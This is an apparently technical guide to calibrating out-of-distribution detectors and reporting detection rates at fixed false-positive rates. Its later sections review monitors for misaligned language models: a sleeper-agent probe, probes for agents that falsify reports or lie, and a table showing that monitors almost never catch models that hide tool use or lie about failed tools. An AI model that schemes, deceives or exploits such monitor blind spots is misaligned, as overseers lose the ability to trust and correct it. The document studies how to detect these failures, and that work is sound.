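### When the model changes

After a model update, the old threshold no longer has a known false-positive rate. Bista and colleagues advise repeating the whole calibration procedure on fresh in-distribution data before deployment.

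For each new model, Berlin's method fits a map from raw scores to false-positive rates, then converts the rates to a fixed scale on which 0.3 means 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. A team that blocks transactions above 0.5 can therefore keep that setting at every release. On data about card fraud, another named kind of input, the realized rates were within 2.3% of their targets in relative terms, for targets from 10% to 0.1%. The calibration and test data were random parts of one dataset, so this result shows that the map works when nothing else changes.

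An update can also change which detector is best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared OOD detectors built on models that match images with text. Replacing only the underlying model changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 tests. In a wider comparison of seven detectors on 17 ID datasets at a 5% false-positive rate, every detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. After an update, the operator should therefore retest the detection rate as well as the threshold.

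### Fixed and self-updating detectors in 96 settings

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured how well thresholds hold their target false-positive rate for OOD detectors in the strict sense, across 96 combinations of model, ID data and OOD data drawn from images, text and documents. With a 10% target, thresholds set on training data had an average false-positive rate of 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data from the test population had a rate of 10.0%.

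Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between training and test data. Part of it may come from calibrating on the training data, which had already been used to fit many of the models and the step that rescales their features. An operator who calibrates on fresh inputs might see a smaller excess.

Some detectors update themselves using live inputs. One type keeps a dictionary of presumed OOD inputs, adds the most unusual-looking part of each batch to it, and gives higher scores to new inputs that resemble those in the dictionary. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector adds ordinary ones. Similar ordinary inputs then score higher, so the detector adds more of them.

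Balachandran modelled this feedback with one equation. If ρ is the share of the dictionary that is really ID, the chance that the next addition is also ID is about *a* + *b*ρ. The dictionary stops changing when ρ equals that chance, which gives

ρ = *a* / (1 − *b*).

The measured values were about 0.05 for *a* and 0.945 for *b*. If the dictionary started clean, 5% of the first additions would therefore be wrong, but the dictionary would eventually be about 90% wrong.

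More than 90% of the dictionary consisted of ID inputs when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. Average ROC-AUC fell by 0.163 in the main experiments and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. A second type, which collected inputs classified as ID, lost only 0.026. Comparing possible additions with a frozen set of ID data prevented the large drop in ROC-AUC, but the safer dictionary didn't improve detection. In these tests, leaving the score unchanged and updating only the threshold would have worked at least as well.

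### Correcting the threshold from unlabelled traffic

Balachandran's correction for the threshold needs no labels. The share of live inputs above a threshold is

alarm rate = (1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR.

The last term can't be negative, so the false-positive rate is at most the alarm rate divided by 1 − π. If the share of OOD inputs is at most π_up, a threshold that flags a share α · (1 − π_up) of live traffic keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. For example, if α is 10% and at most 5% of inputs are OOD, the detector should flag the top 9.5%.

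The limit π_up can come from a policy or from the data. To estimate it from the data, Balachandran calculates each live input's conformal p-value against the old calibration set. If nothing has changed and every input is ID, half of the p-values exceed 0.5. If only 47.5% do, the shortfall suggests that 5% of inputs are OOD. Drift that raises ID scores also reduces the share of p-values above 0.5, which makes the estimate of π too high and the threshold stricter than necessary. The estimate can be too low if OOD inputs often look ordinary and there is little drift to offset this effect.

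The method also subtracts a margin for sampling error, roughly √(ln(2/η) / (2*n*)) for *n* live inputs, where η is the accepted chance of failure. With 10,000 inputs and η at 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. That is a small part of a 10% budget but exceeds a 1% budget, in which case the detector would flag nothing. Applying the order-statistic rule to live scores, with α · (1 − π_up) as the budget, would give a much smaller margin at low rates.

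Balachandran tested the correction in 1,695 runs where drift had raised the false-positive rate to at least 12% and at most 10% of inputs were OOD. The corrected rate was below 10% in every run and averaged 4.2%. However, the median run kept only 67% of the detections that a threshold set on correctly labelled test data would have made.

### When harmless drift and real contamination look identical

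Some of that loss is unavoidable for any method that uses only unlabelled scores. Balachandran's proof compares two situations. In an original population of ID scores, the threshold is the value that a share α of the scores exceed, and the tail consists of the scores above it.

- In the first situation, ordinary inputs have drifted. A share π of them now have scores distributed like the tail, and the rest are as before. There are no OOD inputs.
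- In the second, ordinary inputs have not changed, but a share π of traffic is OOD and has scores distributed like the tail.

The live scores have the same distribution in both situations, so any method must choose its threshold in the same way. Suppose the threshold catches a share *u* of the OOD inputs in the second situation. It then flags a share *u* of the tail and α*u* of the original population. In the first situation all of those inputs are ID, so the false-positive rate is

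(1 − π) · α*u* + π*u*.

Keeping this at or below α requires

*u* ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With α at 10% and π at 5%, the cap is 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%. With the same α, it is 92% if 1% of inputs are OOD and 53% if 10% are. For the million-input service, with a budget of 0.02% and a base rate of 0.01%, the cap is 67%. Someone who knew the second situation held could keep the original threshold and catch every OOD input.

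The cap applies to this worst case, where OOD inputs get the same scores as unusual ordinary inputs. OOD inputs that score higher than any ordinary input are easier to separate, and in some of Balachandran's runs the correction kept more detections than the cap would allow. An operator can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, but a reviewer who opens 50 flagged photographs can usually see at once whether they show sheep or cars.

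### A monitoring routine

The operator can start by comparing the observed alarm rate with the expected one, (1 − π)α + π · TPR. For detector B in the million-input service, the expected rate is 0.9999 × 0.02% + 0.0001 × 11%, or about 211 alarms a day. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 15 from random variation.

A steady difference between the expected and observed number of false alarms in the first week may come from sampling error in the calibration set rather than drift. When the threshold is set from 100,000 ID inputs, the long-run average would lie between about 120 and 300 false alarms a day in 95% of calibrations. The operator should use the first weeks of reviewed alarms to measure the starting rate.

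If the count later rises to 400 a day, the formula allows two very different explanations. The false-positive rate may have nearly doubled, or about 1,700 more OOD inputs a day may be arriving, of which detector B catches 11%. An audit of a random sample of alarms can distinguish them:

FPR = alarm rate × share of audited alarms that are false / (1 − π).

If the detector flags 0.04% of live inputs and 95 of 100 audited alarms are false, the false-positive rate is 0.04% × 0.95, or 0.038%. The 95% interval is narrow, about 0.035% to 0.039%, because nearly all the audited alarms are false. Estimating the same rate from random traffic would require reviewing hundreds of thousands of inputs.

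| Alarm rate | Audit | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mostly false, as before | Ordinary inputs score higher | Recalibrate on new ID data |
| Higher | Many more correct alarms | More OOD inputs are arriving | Keep the threshold and find more reviewers |
| Lower | Mostly false, as before | Ordinary inputs score lower | Recalibrate to use the whole budget |

Missed OOD inputs don't trigger alarms, so an audit of alarms can't count them. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, have people label every alarm and a random share *p* of the other inputs, then count each OOD input found among those others 1/*p* times. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same sampling to detect changes in the kinds of OOD input.

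Random checks work well only if OOD inputs are fairly common. In the million-input service, 50 checks a day would find a missed OOD input about once every 225 days. Sampling heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results accordingly is more efficient. Between scores of 2.33 and 3.54, about one input in 250 is OOD, so 50 checks a day there would find one about every five days.

The operator can also compare the whole distribution of recent scores with that of the calibration set. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for classifiers of harmful prompts, which are not strictly OOD detectors. Leong's monitor measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, using the latest 100 or 200 scores. It detected 87% of the changes, but most were easy to detect because they replaced harmless prompts with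 harmful ones. On mixed production traffic, the monitor's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

Such a monitor may also miss a change in the false-positive rate, which is the change that matters most. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the gap at the threshold is one percentage point, but a single comparison of two sets of 100 scores needs a gap of about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level. Counting alarms is a more direct way to check the rate.

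Repeated checks of the false-positive rate need a test that accounts for the number of checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that tests on a rolling window don't control false alarms over continuous monitoring. For example, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test that the operator can check at any time. Like SCOPE's test for OOD streams, it keeps a running product that starts at 1. For each ID input, the operator multiplies it by

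1 + λ · (*z* − α),

where *z* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how strongly each result counts. If the false-positive rate never exceeds α, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

The test needs labels, but when OOD inputs are rare, labeling only the alarms is enough, because nearly all other inputs are ID. With λ at 0.2 and a budget of 0.02%, each false alarm multiplies the product by about 1.2, and a full day of other inputs divides it by e⁴⁰. At 200 false alarms a day, the product tends to shrink. At 250 a day, it typically reaches 100 in about a day, and at 400 a day, it typically takes three or four hours.

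After a long quiet period, the product may be so small that it takes weeks to recover. Restarting it every Monday avoids this but can produce up to one false warning every two years on average. It is then reasonable to recalibrate whenever the product reaches 100, and after every change to the model, its preprocessing or its reference data.

The new calibration set should consist of recent inputs, and a person should check the highest-scoring ones before the threshold is changed. Without this check, if a new kind of OOD input has caused the extra alarms, recalibration will raise the threshold until most of those inputs pass without an alarm.

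## Measuring and reporting performance at a fixed false-positive rate

An operator choosing between detectors usually has to rely on the figures in published papers. The most useful figure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine-learning models made this their standard measure after 2021.

### How privacy research changed its measure

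A membership inference attack predicts whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It detects one named kind of input, training records, so it is not strictly an OOD detector. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that most papers judged these attacks by accuracy or ROC-AUC. Their main example was the simplest attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's loss (its error) on it is low. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. At a 0.1% false-positive rate it caught 0% of members, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. The attack was good only at recognising non-members, which does little harm to anyone's privacy.

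Judging attacks by detection at a low false-positive rate changed their ranking. These are four of the results on the same image collection:

| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced mix | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss (Yeom and others) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Outliers only (Long and others) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Loss adjusted for each image's difficulty (Sablayrolles and others) | 56.3% | 1.7% |
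| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They preferred this to precision because the share of training-set members in the population is often unknown.

The recommendation caught on. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) calls it "standard practice" to compare attacks this way, typically at false-positive rates of 0, 0.1% and 1%. *Finding Connections* (2026) uses results at those three rates as its primary measure and gives ROC-AUC mainly for comparison with earlier work. However, *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) still treats ROC-AUC as primary and reports detection only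 at a 5% false-positive rate.

### The same standard for misalignment detectors

Rare events matter just as much for catching deceptive or otherwise misaligned models. The proposal for this setting is to report the detection rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on log-log axes. Anthropic's follow-up figures for its sleeper-agent probe use this format.

A logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100% gives false-positive rates below 1% half of the plot's width instead of a hundredth. Random flagging still appears as a straight diagonal, so a dent like detector A's is easy to see. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, and *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which plots membership attacks this way, leaves out points at zero. The plot can also look more precise than the data allow. With 500 ID inputs, the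 lowest rate above zero is 0.2%, and the curve just above it depends on a handful of inputs.

Recent work on misaligned models follows the proposal only in part. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1% false-positive rate for its main results, while Gao uses 5% and 10%. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for agents that falsify their reports, and gives a ROC-AUC of 0.979 with detection rates of 18.9%, 56.8% and 100% at false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. However, the detection rates are per task and the false-positive rates are per turn. A 1% false-positive rate per turn means an 18% chance of at least one false positive over 20 independent turns.

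*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares probes for lies by ROC-AUC and by the share of lies caught at a default threshold of 0.5, but does not report the false-positive rate at that threshold. In one test, a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.62 caught 97% of lies. Because a ROC curve never falls, the area under it is at least TPR × (1 − FPR). The probe's false-positive rate must therefore have been at least about 35%, which makes the 97% much less impressive.

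None of these four studies gives a detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and most had too few ordinary cases to measure one. Researchers who detect AI-written text can collect ordinary cases more easily, and *WaveDetect* (2026) reports detection at 0.1%.

### What the other summaries measure

Detectors A, B and C have the same ROC-AUC, but other common summaries rank them in opposite orders:

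| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FPR at 95% detection (lower is better) | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Detection at 1% FPR | 16.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Average detection over FPRs up to 1% | 7% | 38% | 69% |
| Standardized partial AUC up to 1% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area, 1% of inputs OOD | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs. This suits an operator who must catch nearly all OOD inputs. Other operators would never use that threshold, and here FPR95 makes A look best.

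**Partial AUC.** The partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of α is

pAUC = ∫₀^α TPR(*u*) d*u*.

Dividing it by α gives the average detection rate over that range. Since the result covers several strict thresholds, it depends less on one lucky or unlucky point than a single detection rate does. It also gives weight to thresholds far stricter than the operator needs. The statistician Donna McClish proposed a standardized form,

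½ · (1 + (pAUC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)),

which is 0.5 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect detector. Some software returns this form without saying so prominently. A reader could easily mistake detector B's 0.69 for a poor ordinary ROC-AUC, so a paper should state both the range and the form.

**Precision-recall area** is the average precision over all detection rates. It emphasises the top of the ranking, where precision is high, but it depends on the base rate in the test set. For detector B it is 0.95 when half of the inputs are OOD, 0.40 when 1% are and about 0.03 when 0.01% are. A figure from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance in a service where OOD inputs are rare. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that the area also changes with the choice of positive class.

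Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) because two detectors can have the same ROC curve even when one leaves a much wider gap between ID and OOD scores. With a wider gap, a slightly misplaced threshold causes fewer errors. For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-positive rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. A lower AUTC is better.

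The area under the false-positive curve is simply the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the mean OOD score. Hence

AUTC = ½ · (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)).

Like the midpoint threshold, AUTC therefore depends only on the two means. It also changes when a developer rescales the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. For the ten photographs, AUTC is 0.32. Taking the square root of every score raises it to 0.36 without changing the ranking.

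A comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues shows the risk of choosing a detector by AUTC. On a collection of small photographs, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.264 versus 0.336, where lower is better). But at a 5% false-positive rate, SNGP missed 14.1% of the OOD photographs, while ODIN missed only 4.3%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC together with error rates at a fixed threshold, and an operator who has to keep false positives under a set limit should give those error rates much more weight.

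### How many false alarms a figure rests on

With 500 ID test inputs, a 1% false-positive rate means five false alarms. If *k* of *n* independent inputs raise an alarm, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from

the 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) to the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

| False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |
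| 5 of 500 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

When a test produces ten false alarms, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is nearly four times the lower end. That seems about the most uncertainty a published figure should have. To expect at least ten false alarms, a test needs at least 1,000 in-distribution inputs at a 1% false-positive rate and 10,000 at 0.1%.

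Having few positive cases causes the same difficulty. The 18.9% in *AgentDecept* is 7 of 37 cases, with an interval from 8% to 35%. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) had 13 members and 103 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. With the strictest privacy protection, the attacks caught none of the 13 members at low false-positive rates. The paper presents this as evidence that the protection works, but the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 25%.

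*Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) suggests basing the low false-positive rate on the size of the test set. It allows a number of false positives equal to the natural logarithm of that size, rounded up, which is seven for 500 records and ten for 10,000. This avoids rates that the data can't support, but papers with test sets of different sizes would report results at different rates. Results are easier to compare when papers use the same fixed rates and leave out any for which they have too little data.

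A low detection rate may also be due to chance. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 1,000 ID inputs and 20 of 1,000 OOD inputs. Flagging 30 of the 2,000 inputs at random would catch at least 20 OOD inputs about 5% of the time. *A hierarchical approach* describes a test of this kind for privacy attacks.

### Intervals for both rates

If the researcher fixed the threshold before the test, the exact binomial formula gives separate confidence intervals for the false-positive rate and the detection rate at that threshold. Gao reports results for the agent monitors this way. For the activation monitor at the 10% false-positive budget, the interval is 10.6% to 29.3% for the false-positive rate (14 of 75 cases) and 35.8% to 69.0% for the detection rate (20 of 38).

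A result such as "50% detection at a 1% false-positive rate" refers to a threshold whose true false-positive rate is exactly 1%, but researchers can only estimate that threshold. If detector B's threshold comes from 500 ID inputs, its true false-positive rate could be from 0.3% to 2.3%. Its true detection rate could then be from 35% to 63%, even with unlimited OOD examples. An interval based only on the number of OOD inputs would leave out this uncertainty.

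The bootstrap includes both sources of error:

1. Draw a new ID sample of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and set the threshold on it again.
2. Draw a new OOD sample in the same way and measure the share above that threshold.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap gives rough estimates when only a few ID scores lie above the threshold. It also has to resample whole independent units. For example, *Scalable next-scale autoregression* resamples medical cases rather than individual image slices, because slices from one case resemble each other.

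A researcher comparing two detectors should use the same resampled inputs for both and calculate the difference on each resample. Gao did this for high-stakes requests. Adding activations gave a 26-point gain at the 5% false-positive budget, with an interval of 15 to 43. At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points with an interval of −2 to 22, so it may have been chance.

A separate ID test set can also show whether calibration worked. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *n* calibration scores, the number of false alarms among *M* new ID inputs follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters *M*, *r* and *n* − *r* + 1. This distribution accounts for chance in both the calibration and the test. Gao used it to show that 14 false alarms in 75 cases were very unlikely to be due to chance.

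### Thresholds chosen on the test set

A researcher who tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best result has used the test labels to choose the threshold. This practice is common in industrial anomaly detection, which uses camera images to find defective products. For example, *BayPrAnoMeta* (2026) reports the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, at whichever threshold makes it highest on the test images.

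Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, in *The Threshold Paradox* (2026), chose thresholds using only some of the labelled defects in MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs in 15 categories, then tested them on all the defects. A threshold chosen with a tenth of the leather defects missed 30 of the 92. For tiles, they left out two related types of surface damage, and the threshold missed 28 of those 30 defects. A threshold chosen with those types included caught all 30. A benchmark that tunes on every type of defect reports this second kind of result, even though a factory that meets a new type is using a threshold chosen without examples of it.

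They also replaced the test-set threshold of Dinomaly, a leading detector, with one based only on normal training images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 79%, although Dinomaly still caught essentially every defect. The published figures imply that it flagged well over half of the normal test images, although the threshold was meant to flag only 2.5%. Test-set tuning is only part of the explanation. Dinomaly gives normal training images lower scores than new normal images, so setting the threshold on fresh normal images might have avoided much of the loss, but the problem was not visible in the original 98% accuracy.

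The bias does not always change which detector performs best. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) replaced thresholds informed by test labels with the 95th and 99th percentiles of normal validation scores. The same model still performed best, and some models scored higher at the 95th percentile. The bias is also easy to avoid. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) chooses its threshold on validation data alone to keep test results from influencing it.

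Feng and colleagues set their 1% threshold on the same 2,160 ID test conversations they used to measure the false-positive rate. This is a milder fault, because they used no OOD examples to set the threshold. But it means the measured rate is 1% by construction, while the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

### One threshold, separate results

Some benchmarks choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset. An operator can't do this without knowing in advance what kind of OOD input will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on photographs of house numbers, which it had to recognise as OOD. At the threshold where both error rates on that dataset were equal, it missed 18.5% of the house numbers and flagged the same share of ID images. With one threshold for all datasets, set for a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers but only 4.3% of another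 OOD dataset. FPR95 with OOD as positive has the same flaw, because its threshold also depends on the OOD dataset, while detection at a fixed false-positive rate avoids it.

The results for each kind of OOD input should stay separate. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a classifier of unsafe conversations, on a restricted set of failures and tested it on seven kinds it had not seen. A guard model is not strictly an OOD detector, but they also combined it with two scores that are, one based on how improbable the text is and one on distance in activation space. All of these detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate:

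| Kind of failure | Guard model | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The published averages are 38.8% and 45.7%, but they include an eighth test set of familiar failures, and both versions caught about 91% of those. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds, the averages are 31% and 39%. An operator couldn't tell from either average that three kinds of failure get through almost every time. An average also depends on which datasets the researcher included.

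Reports also need a separate line for harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The combined monitor flagged 97.8% of ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. These are OOD by the strict definition, so the alarms are correct, but the operator of a service with Swahili-speaking users would consider them false. Feng and colleagues showed that the problem is easy to fix once noticed. In a version that added only the distance score to the guard model, including 20 Swahili conversations in the reference data cut the rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

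### A sample report for detector B

This report is for a hypothetical case in which the animal app receives a million photographs a day and uses detector B. The counts are invented but consistent with B's score distributions. When judging a paper against this report, the first things to check are where the threshold came from and how many false alarms each rate is based on. A study with only 2,000 ID test inputs should leave out the two strictest rates.

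| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag photographs that do not show a real animal |
| Positive class | OOD |
| Alarm unit | One photograph, which costs one review |
| False-alarm budget | 0.02%, from 200 reviews a day |
| Calibration data | 100,000 recent animal photographs, one per user |
| Threshold | 3.54, the 20th highest calibration score (conformal rule), frozen before the test |
| ID test data | 100,000 recent animal photographs from other users |
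| OOD test data | 1,000 photographs of each of three kinds, with no role in building the detector or setting the threshold |
| Calibration check | 23 false alarms in the test; expected range 9 to 34 |
| Expected workload | 230 false alarms a day (95% interval 146 to 345) and about 11 correct ones, if one photograph in 10,000 is OOD and the three kinds are equally common |
| Precision | About 5% under the same assumptions |
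| ROC-AUC | 0.95, for comparison with other papers |
| Not tested | Other kinds of OOD input, deliberate evasion, later changes in users or the model |

The thresholds for the other three rates come from the same calibration set. Brackets give exact 95% intervals at each frozen threshold.

| Target FPR | Realized FPR | Vehicles caught | Household objects caught | Toy animals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
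| 5% | 4.97% (4.83% to 5.10%) | 91% (89% to 93%) | 77% (74% to 79%) | 58% (55% to 61%) |
| 1% | 1.01% (0.95% to 1.08%) | 72% (69% to 75%) | 51% (47% to 54%) | 28% (25% to 31%) |
| 0.1% | 0.104% (0.085% to 0.126%) | 38% (35% to 41%) | 21% (18% to 23%) | 8% (6% to 9%) |
| 0.02% (in use) | 0.023% (0.015% to 0.035%) | 21% (19% to 24%) | 10% (8% to 12%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
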